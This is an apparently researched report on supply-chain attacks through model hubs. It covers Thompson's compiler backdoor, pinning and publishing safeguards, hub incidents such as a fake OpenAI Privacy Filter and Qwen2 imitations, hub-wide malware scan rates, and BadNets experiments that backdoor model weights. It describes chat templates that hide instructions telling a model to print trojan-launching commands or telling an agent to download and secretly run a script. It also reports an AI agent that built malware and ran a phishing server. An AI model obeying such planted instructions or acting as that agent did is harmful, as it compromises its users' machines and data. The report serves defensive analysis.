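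Thompson described a compiler with two hidden functions. When it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program accept a secret password. When it compiled a new compiler, it added both hidden functions to that compiler. After building this compiler once, the attacker could delete both functions from its source code. Anyone who later read the source of the login program and the compiler would find nothing wrong, but each compiler would still add the backdoor to the next one.

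Anyone who reads source code therefore also has to trust the tools that process it. The SolarWinds attackers exploited that trust with a simpler method. Their malicious source file existed only while the build was running, so a reviewer who read the stored code afterward would have seen the clean original.

Programmers can test a compiler for the kind of backdoor Thompson described. In 2005 David A. Wheeler described a test that uses a second, independent compiler. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final file with the suspect one, bit for bit. If the builds are reproducible and the files match, the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source does not, unless someone has sabotaged the second compiler in the same way. The test depends on source code that fully determines the result.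 No equivalent exists for a large model, because an independent training run would produce different weights even if everyone involved was honest.

The compiler does resemble a parent model. A team can read all of its own fine-tuning code and every customer conversation in its dataset, find no problem, and still end up with a backdoor from the weights it started with. The team knows little about those weights, which make up most of its product.

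### Which software practices help with models

Pinning, or specifying the exact version of a component, works for models much as it does for packages. LiteLLM reported that the March attack did not affect its official container image because the image used pinned dependencies. CISA advised npm users to pin packages to safe releases from before 16 September 2025, and Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning for Hugging Face models. If someone else re-registers an abandoned name, the new repository will not contain the pinned version, so the download should fail. Pinning does not help if the pinned version already contains a backdoor.

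Model hubs could also adopt the measures that package registries use to protect publishers' accounts, since a stolen token has the same effect on both. GitHub, which owns npm, responded to the worm with stricter rules, described in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. It planned to require a second proof of identity from developers who publish from their own machines, and to limit the life of certain tokens to seven days. It also encouraged trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts releases from a project's build system without a stored password.

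Such measures make an attack harder but do not guarantee that a release is safe. After March, LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing, signed its container images and restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. In October the team temporarily loosened the restriction so that two engineers could deliver fixes to customers, and in the same week an attacker with three engineers' credentials took over the process. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that its own release pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version. According to Microsoft, the npm worm variant could also publish through trusted publishing, so an infected package might carry a valid record of its origin.

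IT-Administrator notes that in October the project's official source code on GitHub did not contain the malware. Investigators could therefore compare the signed package with clean source. If the same thing happened to a company that publishes models, the altered weights would also have a valid signature, but there would be no source to compare them with. The publisher would need a trustworthy earlier copy, which might not exist for a newly trained model.

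Calling a model "open source" can give a false sense of security. Outsiders can read the code of an open-source package and often rebuild the package from it. Most publishers of open-weight models release the weights without the data needed to reproduce them. A company that trusts popular packages because many people can inspect them has much less reason to trust popular weights.

The advice to install updates promptly is also harder to apply to models. A new version of a package usually fixes known faults, and a programmer can see what else it changes. A new version of a model may behave differently in ways its publisher never mentions, so a company has to test it almost as thoroughly as a model from an unknown publisher.

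Backdoors in a model's weights may also take much longer to detect than malicious packages. PyPI stopped offering the malicious LiteLLM versions after about 40 minutes in March and less than two hours in October. Aikido, a Belgian security firm that scans updates to the main code registries, spotted the attack on the 18 npm packages the same day. A similar service could scan a hub's pickle and Python files for suspicious code, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code. The backdoored model could remain on the hub for years while people build new models from it.

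## Reported attacks on model hubs

In the best-documented attacks on model hubs so far, the harm came from program code or text, and the model weights were either ordinary or missing. Security companies discovered most of these attacks. Their published reports usually describe what an attacker uploaded and how it worked, but contain much less about who downloaded it and what happened to them.

### Early discoveries

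In early 2024, the software security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden, unwanted actions when a user loaded them. Hugging Face had not detected any of them. According to an Ars Technica article reposted by l33tdawg (2024), most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. JFrog considered 10 of them "truly malicious" because loading them compromised the user's security. One model caused particular concern because it opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone else send commands to the victim's computer. These figures count uploads, so they do not show whether any ordinary user loaded one of the models.

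A year later, in February 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, reported two models that also opened reverse shells. Their code detected the operating system and adapted to it. Screenshots of the repositories suggest the models had been on the hub for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. The pickle files were malformed, and Hugging Face's scanner stopped with an error instead of reporting the dangerous function calls. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner.

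Few people can have found these two models by accident, since they did not imitate a well-known model. Their author had also compressed them in an unusual way, so PyTorch's normal loading function could not open them unless the user unpacked them first. Karlo Zanki, the ReversingLabs engineer who found them, thought they looked more like a trial of a new method than an attack on anyone in particular. JFrog's researchers argued the opposite about such uploads, because a researcher's demonstration usually does nothing harmful, whereas these models would have given a stranger control of a real user's machine. Neither company identified the author.

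### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text and removes it. By 7 May an imitation repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter had reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository installed a program for stealing passwords.

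The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the whole repository and run one of its files to start the model. That file printed what looked like normal training output while it fetched and ran other programs in the background. The last of these collected saved browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attacker. The attack worked only on Windows, and failed on Linux and Mac computers without showing an error.

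Usual precautions such as checking the file format of the weights or the "trust_remote_code" setting would not have helped, because the user ran the harmful file directly. Pinning a version would have protected the user only partly, because the file took its commands from a public website, where the attacker could change them without touching the repository. The best defence was to notice that the publisher was not OpenAI.

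In under 18 hours the repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, which sells security products for AI, considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a surname and three digits. This is good evidence that someone faked the likes, but it does not show how many of the downloads were real. The faked popularity helped the attack reach more people, because the trending list shows a repository to users who were not looking for it.

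In *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, Fadilpašić used the download count to claim an attack on "more than 240,000 computers". HiddenLayer did not report how many computers were infected, but it told anyone who had run the file on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised.

Hugging Face had removed the repository by 8 May, but HiddenLayer found six more that another account had uploaded on 24 April. Their names referred to models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. They contained nearly the same code as the first and took their commands from the same web address. One of the attacker's servers had also distributed a program connected to an earlier malware campaign on npm. According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers attribute that type of malware to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns "possibly linked". The shared server does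 not prove a link, because attackers can rent or sell servers to each other.

In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face and reached some internal datasets and credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* identifies the intruder as OpenAI's models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face was still investigating and had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

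### Imitations of Qwen2

People who run servers often test them with a small model before loading a large one. In September 2026, an attacker began exploiting this habit by uploading repositories to Hugging Face that posed as small test versions of Qwen2, an older language model from Alibaba. Pluto Security found 31 of these repositories on seven accounts (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The attacker was apparently targeting owners of GPU servers who use Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for running models.

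If the user had turned on "trust_remote_code", the attacker's Python code ran before the network loaded, so the attack didn't need a software flaw. The most popular repository, qwen2-tiny, contained no network. Its code installed a miner, a program that uses the machine's processors to earn cryptocurrency, and disguised it as part of Linux. It also deleted any miners left by other attackers, and some versions opened a reverse shell. A user would probably have noticed that no model loaded, but only after the miner had started running.

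Hugging Face's automatic checks missed qwen2-tiny because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the harmful part was Python code that was not on any scanner's list. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the first accounts. A few days later 19 new repositories appeared, and a later version included a script that could break out of a container and take over the whole server. Hugging Face had blocked qwen2-tiny by the time Pluto published its findings, but a copy under another account was still available.

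Pluto found better evidence of victims than exists for the other attacks. Its researchers saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining cryptocurrency at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Pluto also estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

Judging by that sum, most of the downloads probably led to no infection or only a short one, unless the attacker had other wallets with much more in them. By 28 October, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, and all the repositories together had over 32,000. If every download had put one GPU to work for a single day, the attacker would have earned less than one cent per GPU-hour. Mining usually pays far less than the $2.50 an hour that renting such a GPU might cost, but more than one cent.

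Pluto suspects a Chinese-speaking criminal who was after money. The code contained comments in simplified Chinese, the attacker rented servers from Alibaba's cloud service, and the hours of activity were consistent with that suspicion. None of this identifies a person, and anyone can write comments in Chinese or rent Alibaba's servers.

*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a similar imitation from earlier, in March. The repository contained only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, which opened a reverse shell. Even the smallest real Qwen2 takes up about a gigabyte, so anyone who checked the file size could have seen that something was wrong. The repository stayed up for three days and had 108 downloads. The paper reports that none of the hub's scanners had raised an alarm and that some had not yet examined the file.

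### Altered chat templates in GGUF files

Pillar Security (2025) announced in July 2025 that an attacker could hide instructions in the chat template of a GGUF file. It had told Hugging Face and the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, in June. Their replies indicated that they did not consider this a flaw in their platforms and that users were responsible for vetting models. Fogel, who led Pillar's work, later tested the method with colleagues in the 2026 study of chat templates.

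Real attacks followed in November 2026. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported that Malspark, a security project, had scanned all public models on Hugging Face and found five malicious repositories, two from an account named Mir2k and three from timdedid. All five advertised "uncensored" models, which have been altered to refuse fewer requests. People other than the original developer often publish these versions, so users who want one are used to downloading from strangers.

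Mir2k hid a trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer, after the weights in each of its two model files. Programs that run GGUF files read only the parts listed at the start of the file, so they never read the trojan and the model worked normally. The safetensors library would have refused such a file because it accepts no data beyond the weights listed in the header.

The trojan was dangerous because the chat template added a hidden message instructing the model to begin every answer with a line of Windows commands. A user who ran that line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. Loading the model or chatting with it did no harm. The attacker was relying on the fact that people often ask language models for technical help and run the commands in the answer. But the commands would have looked odd at the top of an answer about cooking, and some users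 must have ignored them.

A single inspection of a repository proves little, because its files can change afterwards. Mir2k uploaded its two files with harmless templates on 22 and 24 November and replaced the templates with malicious ones only on 26 November, according to Malspark's report as recounted in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). Somebody who read the templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. People who downloaded a file before the change have the trojan on their disks but not the instruction that would lead them to start it.

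Mir2k also seems to have planned further ahead. On 22 November the account created 12 empty repositories named after models people expected but that did not exist yet, including Qwen4-27B, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). If the real Qwen4-27B had come out, users searching for it might have found Mir2k's repository among the first results.

The attack by timdedid targeted AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to run commands. It consisted of three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) dates them to 21 and 22 November. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for the agent to download a script and run it out of sight.

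This could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. In an ordinary chat window, the model could not have carried out the instruction. An agent with permission could do so without anyone copying anything, so its user was less likely to notice than a user of Mir2k's models. Malspark could not obtain the script, and nobody has reported what it did.

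Mir2k's trojan could read saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and webcam video, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. It also targeted two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

By 27 November the five repositories had 2,428 downloads, 1,946 of them for Mir2k's two models. By the next day, when Faisal's article appeared, the count had risen to 2,807 and Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. The timdedid models had been up for about a week. Mir2k's models had been up for four to six days, but had contained the malicious templates for no more than about two days.

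Removal from one hub did not stop the attack elsewhere. On 29 November, Cornelißen found a copy of one timdedid model on Ollama, another service for downloading models. The copy had been downloaded 173 times, and its hash matched the one Malspark had published.

Düzgün cites more than 2,400 "victims" in the report's title, but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. There is no figure for infected computers.

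### The models that an AI agent built

On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what it called a tuned version of a small Llama model. The repository contained code for stealing passwords and keys, but no usable weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it and published that machine's secrets. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) recounts how JFrog used those secrets to trace the attack to an AI agent.

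The secrets included a key for OpenAI's services, a database password and a list of the agent's tasks. They showed that the agent was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as part of ARTEX, a system in which a language model plans and carries out attacks. They also showed that it was operating a phishing server, which tricks people into giving away their logins. The agent had apparently run the model to test it, without anticipating that the code would attack its own machine too.

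The code could harm another user only if that user loaded the model with "trust_remote_code" on, or if older or carelessly configured software let it run through pickle files or the chat template. It sent whatever it found to a Hugging Face repository that the attacker controlled.

The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to see how a loading library would react. Five hours after the first model, it published a fake Mistral model without weights under a new account name. Hugging Face showed no warning for this one. The model's code searched for folders and settings that suggest a particular model-hosting service was the target.

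Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that an outside victim's data had reached the attacker. Judging by their names, only two of the repositories were presented as finished models, while nine were tests and two were for stolen data, so calling them "13 malicious models" would be misleading.

JFrog does not know who was directing the agent. The phishing server suggests a criminal, but security testers also use such servers when clients hire them to attack their systems. The agent worked through two fake models and a series of tests within hours, despite a serious mistake at the start. If attempts become that quick and easy, an attacker will lose very little when a repository is removed on its first day.

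### Downloads, victims and missing cases

Download counts can understate use, but they are much more likely to overstate the number of victims in the 2026 attacks. Every attack that year required more than a download, such as the user running a file by hand or having turned on a setting. Researchers studying the attacks probably also made some of the downloads.

How long a model stayed up is also hard to interpret. The fake Privacy Filter topped the trending list and was gone within about a day, while the two models that ReversingLabs found attracted no attention and lasted more than eight months. Popularity seems to attract researchers as well as victims. An attacker targeting one company would not need many downloads, and their model might stay up for much longer.

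Luck also helped the investigators. Pluto found the first group of Qwen2 imitations because the attacker had left backup files in a test account, and JFrog learned about the agent from secrets the agent had published by mistake. Reports like these may miss more careful attackers.

Attackers can be difficult to tell from testers. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a model named test-lora-weights, whose pickle files read sensitive data and contacted outside servers when loaded. The name suggests an experiment, but a real attacker could choose the same name to look harmless. Hugging Face had flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

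Users also sometimes report legitimate files by mistake. In *Illegal or restricted content*, Lionhearrtt reported a 44-byte file to Hugging Face as suspicious, then withdrew the complaint. The file was a researcher's demonstration of a flaw in a program that reads GGUF files, and was clearly documented as such. A count of user reports would include both this file and the fake Privacy Filter.

Some attacks use a hub only as free web space. Satou (2026) found in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* that, in April 2026, the people behind a malicious npm package were storing both their malware and their stolen data on Hugging Face. Their victims had installed the package and may never have downloaded a model.

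A larger campaign in late November advertised cheating tools for the game Roblox. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog counted 3,501 Spaces (web pages for demonstrating models) and 201 model repositories. Some of those repositories held only a fake page, and others were empty. The pages led visitors to other sites with instructions to run a command that installed a password stealer. Counting those 201 repositories as malicious models would make attacks through models look far more common than these reports suggest.

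The companies that publish these reports also have something to sell. ReversingLabs offered a white paper on AI and supply chain security in the middle of its account of the two models. Pillar described hidden template instructions as "invisible to both users and security systems", although a template is a short text and Pillar's own first recommendation was to inspect it. Malspark's report promotes a scanner that the project released at the same time, though the scanner is free.

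This interest affects headlines and estimates more than technical details, which other people can check, as Cornelißen did by comparing hashes. HiddenLayer's account also has some support, since Hugging Face confirmed that the fake Privacy Filter broke its rules and removed it. Statements about who was responsible or how many people were at risk have much less support.

### Altered weights

No confirmed criminal attack has used altered weights alone. The attackers described above used pickle instructions, Python files, a misleading model card or a chat template, and several did not include a working model. Researchers have shown that altered weights can do harm, for instance with PoisonGPT, a language model they edited to make a false claim.

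Criminals may have had little reason to plant backdoors in model weights. A malicious file can steal passwords or cryptocurrency within seconds of a victim running it, and the attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning. A backdoor in weights is useful only if a company builds a product on the model, the trigger reaches that product, and the attacker gains from the wrong answer. A government or a competitor with a particular target might accept those odds, but a thief who earned about $5,000 from more than 32,000 downloads probably would not.

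Attackers may have planted backdoors in the weights of shared models without anyone recognising it. Investigators found the known cases by following clues such as a suspicious script, a strange command or a server address, which a backdoor in weights need not leave. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence that crude attacks on weights are not widespread, but only weak evidence that nobody has carefully attacked a few chosen targets.

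## How common malicious models are, from scans of whole hubs

Incident reports describe only attacks somebody noticed, so they can't show what share of models is malicious. To estimate that share, researchers have to inspect every model on a hub, or at least a large, known number of them.

Gu and colleagues did a small, early survey in 2017 of the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained models. Caffe was a software library for neural networks, and the Zoo was a wiki that listed 39 models, mostly for recognising images. An entry typically linked to a page with a download address for the weights and a hash of the file.

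Twenty-two of the linked pages had no hash for users to check their download against. On another page, the hash did not match the file, but none of the page's 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that the publisher had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. Caffe's download script compared hashes, so people who used it should have seen an error. Perhaps most users downloaded the file by hand.

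The audit, which did not search for malicious models, showed that an attacker who replaced a file would often have gone unnoticed, although a single mismatched hash is weak evidence of how users behave. Even a correct hash offered limited protection, because an attacker could edit the wiki to link to a different page with its own matching hash.

### What the later scans counted

Modern scans cover thousands of times as many models as earlier ones. Some count every model that could contain harmful code, while others are meant to count only those that do.

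Pickle files can contain malicious code, and they are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues had found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but they did not limit their count to new ones. Publishers of new models therefore seem to be moving away from the format. OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM are among those still using it, so the presence of a pickle file is not evidence of bad intentions.

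A scanner looks for specific signs of risk, such as a risky function call. The security company Protect AI has scanned Hugging Face since October 2024. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, out of 1.41 million repositories. That is almost seven issues per flagged model, so the issue count is a poor guide to how many models are affected. The scanner also flags code that could run on a user's machine "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This rule is reasonable for deciding what to block, but it makes 51,700 a poor estimate of the number of attacks.

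In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run code when a user loaded or used them. The flagged share rose from about 0.8% to 3.7% in the later scan. But the company changed tools and added checks for more file formats between the scans, so the increase does not show that models became more dangerous.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, tried to find out what the code in each model did. They scanned 705,991 models in a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Their program took pickle files apart without running them, looked for risky instructions and reconstructed the Python code. It then traced how data moved through that code, because code that reads private settings and sends them to another computer is more suspicious than code that does only one of these things. They analyzed models for Keras,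 another software library, similarly, because a Keras model can include a publisher's own Python function as a layer.

After reviewing the results by hand, they reported 91 malicious models, 76 in pickle formats and 15 in Keras. This count seems to include some researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm. Ten of the models came from a single account, which had labelled them "for research use" and warned people not to download them, but they still opened connections to outside servers when loaded. If these ten are not counted as attacks, the total falls to 81.

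Zhao and colleagues did not inspect GGUF files, which they considered secure given what was known in 2024, and their program did not cover the Python files in model repositories. It would therefore have missed both the Qwen2 imitations and the altered chat templates of 2026.

Another group of researchers looked for name squatting in 2025. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 possible squatters. A similar name is weak evidence of an attack, since people who fine-tune a model often keep part of its name. The researchers found suspicious or harmful characteristics in about 164 of the 1,574 models (10.4%).

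Three scans in 2026 covered chat templates in GGUF files. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes one of these scans, which covered 156,838 models listed in January. He downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which contain the template. After grouping duplicates, he had about 50 different templates and found no malicious ones.

*Canary*, an audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty could run code on the user's computer if the program loading the model had a particular flaw. The other four changed the model's answers. One of these inserted a link and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions, but its repository has "test" in the name, which suggests an experiment. The audit describes its findings as reasons to review a model, not as proof that the model is malicious.

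Düzgün reports that Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF files, according to Faisal. Malspark judged five repositories malicious. These were the Mir2k and timdedid repositories, which used altered chat templates. The scanner Malspark released checks the templates and any data after the weights. Hodgkinson's method could have caught the altered templates but not Mir2k's trojan, which was at the end of the file.

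### From counts to rates

The table converts these counts into rates per million.

| Source | What it counted | Count | Models or repositories covered | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Popular new repositories with pickle files | 929 | 10,023 | 92,700 |
| Protect AI, 2025 | Models with flagged content | 51,700 | 1.41 million | 36,700 |
| Protect AI, earlier scan | Models able to run code | 3,354 | Over 400,000 | Up to 8,400 |
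| Name-squatting study | Names resembling a popular model's | 1,574 | 1,020,755 | 1,540 |
| Name-squatting study | Those with suspicious or harmful characteristics | About 164 | 1,020,755 | 160 |
| *Canary* | Dangerous chat templates | 24 | About 185,000 | 130 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Malicious pickle and Keras models | 91 | 705,991 | 129 |
| Düzgün | Malicious repositories, among those with GGUF files | 5 | 226,310 | 22 |
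| Düzgün | Malicious repositories, among all | 5 | 3,273,389 | 1.5 |
| Hodgkinson | Malicious chat templates | 0 | 156,838 | 0 |

Protect AI's 2025 rate is about 24,000 times Malspark's rate for the whole hub, mostly because they counted different things. Protect AI flagged code that could do harm, whatever its purpose, while Malspark counted files apparently built to attack users.

The rate also depends on which repositories are counted. The five repositories Malspark found amount to 1.5 per million of all repositories, or 22 per million of those with GGUF files. The higher rate is more informative because a repository without a GGUF file could not contain the kind of attack Malspark found. Similarly, leaving out the 133,058 empty repositories in Zhao and colleagues' scan raises the rate from 129 to 159 per million.

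The similar rates from *Canary* and from Zhao and colleagues do not confirm each other, because they come from different years and file formats, and both may include experiments. Malspark's five repositories all appeared in November 2026, so none can be among the 91 from 2024. The low rate for the whole hub therefore does not contradict the earlier one. Many malicious pickle files could have remained on the hub even though Malspark reported only five malicious repositories.

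### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a hub has a million models, 100 of which are malicious. A scanner that catches 99% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 99 malicious models and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the models it flags are malicious.

The scanner is accurate by most standards, but harmless models outnumber malicious ones so heavily that its false alarms far outnumber its correct ones. Counting every alarm as a malicious model would overstate the number of malicious models a hundredfold. If an analyst needed ten minutes for each alarm, checking them all would take about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. For half of the alarms to be right, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless models.

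JFrog (2025) analysed the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning and judged more than 96% of those warnings to be false. JFrog was promoting its own scanner as the remedy, so it had an interest in a high figure, but Zhao and colleagues had found much the same pattern about six months earlier. Of the 3,960 risky functions and layers they list in models, 3,775 were uses of a single Python function, getattr, and they found no malicious use of it. Getattr fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function, but an image-recognition model may use it to fetch an ordinary part of its own network.

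Even if 96% of Protect AI's warnings were also false, about 2,000 flagged models would remain. That is roughly 1,500 per million, still more than ten times Zhao and colleagues' rate. Some of the difference may come from harmless demonstrations. JFrog counts a model as a real threat even if it only opens the Windows calculator to prove that it could have run something else.

A second scanner would eliminate most false alarms if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. In the example, it would reduce the 9,999 false alarms to about 100 and keep 98 of the 99 correct alarms. But scanners tend to react to the same functions. In the popular repositories that Qin and colleagues studied, Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files "unsafe". The researchers classed all 21 as harmless, but each of the three scanners they tried flagged every file.

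Users also learn to ignore frequent warnings. Qin and colleagues found scan results for 8,859 pickle files, and Hugging Face had put a "caution" label on 2,998 of them, about a third. JFrog counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. A user who sees such a label on a well-known model may reasonably conclude it means little, and then ignore it on a malicious one.

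### What the scans miss

A scan covers only what is on the hub at the time, so it can easily miss short-lived attacks. All five repositories that Malspark found appeared between 21 and 24 November, and Hugging Face had disabled them by the 28th. A scan a week earlier or later would have found none of them. Malspark's scan missed the 13 repositories built by an AI agent because Hugging Face had disabled them two days before.

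A low count of malicious repositories on the hub can mean that attacks are rare, or that they are frequent and the hub removes them quickly. The number up on an average day equals the number uploaded per day multiplied by the average number of days they stay up. If five are up on an average day and each lasts five days, attackers upload one a day, or 365 a year. If each lasts eight months, they upload seven or eight a year.

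Zhao and colleagues found malicious uploads increasing, with the highest shares in the first half of 2024. Some of this increase may only reflect deletions, because Hugging Face and the uploaders had had more time to remove older malicious models.

A count can go out of date within days. TechRadar reports that most of the Roblox campaign took place on 29 and 30 November, just after Malspark's scan. Adding the campaign's 201 model repositories to the five Malspark found would raise the rate for the whole hub from 1.5 to 63 per million, although some of the 201 were empty.

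Scans also leave out models that the researchers cannot open. Zhao and colleagues excluded about 55,000 models because of access restrictions. Companies also keep private copies, and Cornelißen warns that removing a model from the hub does not delete them.

Hubs other than Hugging Face receive less attention. Zhao and colleagues list 14 of them, which together had about 90,000 models in July 2024, compared with 752,269 on Hugging Face. Their list omits Ollama, where Cornelißen found a copy of one of the malicious GGUF files.

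Sometimes the harmful part is outside the scanned file. JFrog describes a model that Hugging Face's scanners had marked safe, although loading it made the user's computer download and load a second, malicious model. In the fake Privacy Filter repository, the harmful file was a Python script that users ran themselves.

The largest omission in these scans is behaviour hidden in the weights, because none of them tested how each model behaves. They looked for risky code, suspicious names, altered templates or data in the wrong place. Protect AI also looks for backdoors built into a network's structure in some formats, but a backdoor learned in training needs no unusual structure. A model with such a backdoor would count as harmless in every row of the table, unless it also had a suspicious name or used pickle.

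Researchers could not find such backdoors by trying every possible trigger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows 10^15 possible three-token triggers. Testing all of them on a single model, at a million per second, would take about 32 years. Faster methods exist, but none of the hub-wide scans described here used them. These scans therefore can't show whether the true rate of backdoors in weights is zero or much higher than Malspark's 1.5 per million.

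### Whether a low rate is reassuring

If a company's staff downloaded 10,000 models a year at random, the chance of getting at least one malicious model would be 1 − (1 − r)^10,000, where r is the fraction of models that are malicious. This chance is about 1.5% at Malspark's rate for the whole hub and 72% at Zhao and colleagues' rate, though some of the models counted in the second rate would be harmless demonstrations.

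About half of all downloads go to the 2,875 models that Longpre and colleagues identified. Many researchers and companies use these models and might notice something wrong, so a developer who takes a popular model from its original publisher is probably safer from malicious code than the hub-wide rates suggest.

Attackers also choose names that resemble those of popular models. The study found 1,574 possible squatters on the names of just 100 models, an average of about 16 for each, of which one or two were suspicious or harmful. A developer who searches for a popular model by name and clicks on the wrong result is therefore much more likely to get a suspicious or harmful model than someone who picks a model from the hub at random. The study could also miss imitations of models too new to be among the 100 most downloaded, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter in its first weeks.

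One successful imitation can matter more than the hub-wide rate. The fake Privacy Filter was one repository among more than two million, but it recorded roughly 244,000 downloads. Even if only one in a hundred of those was real, it had about as many downloads as Malspark's five combined had when the scan's results came out. The share of downloads that go to malicious models would measure risk better than the share of repositories, but it is hard to calculate because some attackers inflate their download counts.

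The rates can replace the made-up probabilities in the earlier cost example, where a $5,000 review caught half of all harmful models and each harmful model would cost the company $10 million. Reviewing a randomly chosen model would prevent an average loss of about $645 at Zhao and colleagues' rate, or about $8 at Malspark's. Both amounts are well below $5,000, so the review isn't worthwhile for one company. Checking the publisher's name takes only a minute and protects against the imitations that attackers favour. The calculation leaves out backdoors in weights because there is no measured rate for them.

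## Experiments and proofs on weights with hidden behaviour

Nobody has measured how many shared models have backdoors in their weights, but researchers have built many such models. An attacker needs the altered model to pass the user's tests and the backdoor to survive whatever the user then does to the model.

### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues consider a backdoor successful if the altered model meets the user's accuracy target on clean data and its output differs from that of an honestly trained model whenever the trigger is present. In a targeted attack, the attacker must also have chosen that output in advance. The user often decides the network's architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and must use the same weights to process clean inputs and respond to the trigger.

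In a small test on handwritten digits, researchers added copies of some training images with a bright pixel in one corner, labelled each copy as the next digit up, and trained a standard network on the mixture. The network misread 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the marked copies, and it read more than 99% of marked images as the next digit up. Testing it only on clean images would not have revealed the attack.

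The traffic sign experiment used 8,612 photographs of American signs, divided into stop, speed limit and warning signs. The trigger was a picture at the bottom of the sign, about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
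| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The network with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3% of clean speed limit signs, against 88.3% for the honestly trained network, a gap that the averages don't show. A user who could compare the two networks might have noticed it, but would probably have blamed poor training. The researchers also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the backdoored network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used a single photograph, so it provides little evidence of how often the trick would work from a moving car.

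They then adapted the American network to Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might. They kept the convolutional layers, which pick out features such as edges and shapes, and trained the three final layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the sticker, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. A network adapted in the same way from an unaltered American network scored 72.7% and 70.2%, so the sticker lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 points.

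The backdoor survived because the user kept the layers that recognised the trigger. In the last convolutional layer, the researchers found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons responded to stickers on Swedish signs. The user's images had no stickers, so these neurons stayed inactive while the user trained the new layers. Training adjusts a connection only when a signal passes through it, so the connections from these neurons probably stayed close to their random starting values. A sticker would then send a strong signal through these untrained connections.

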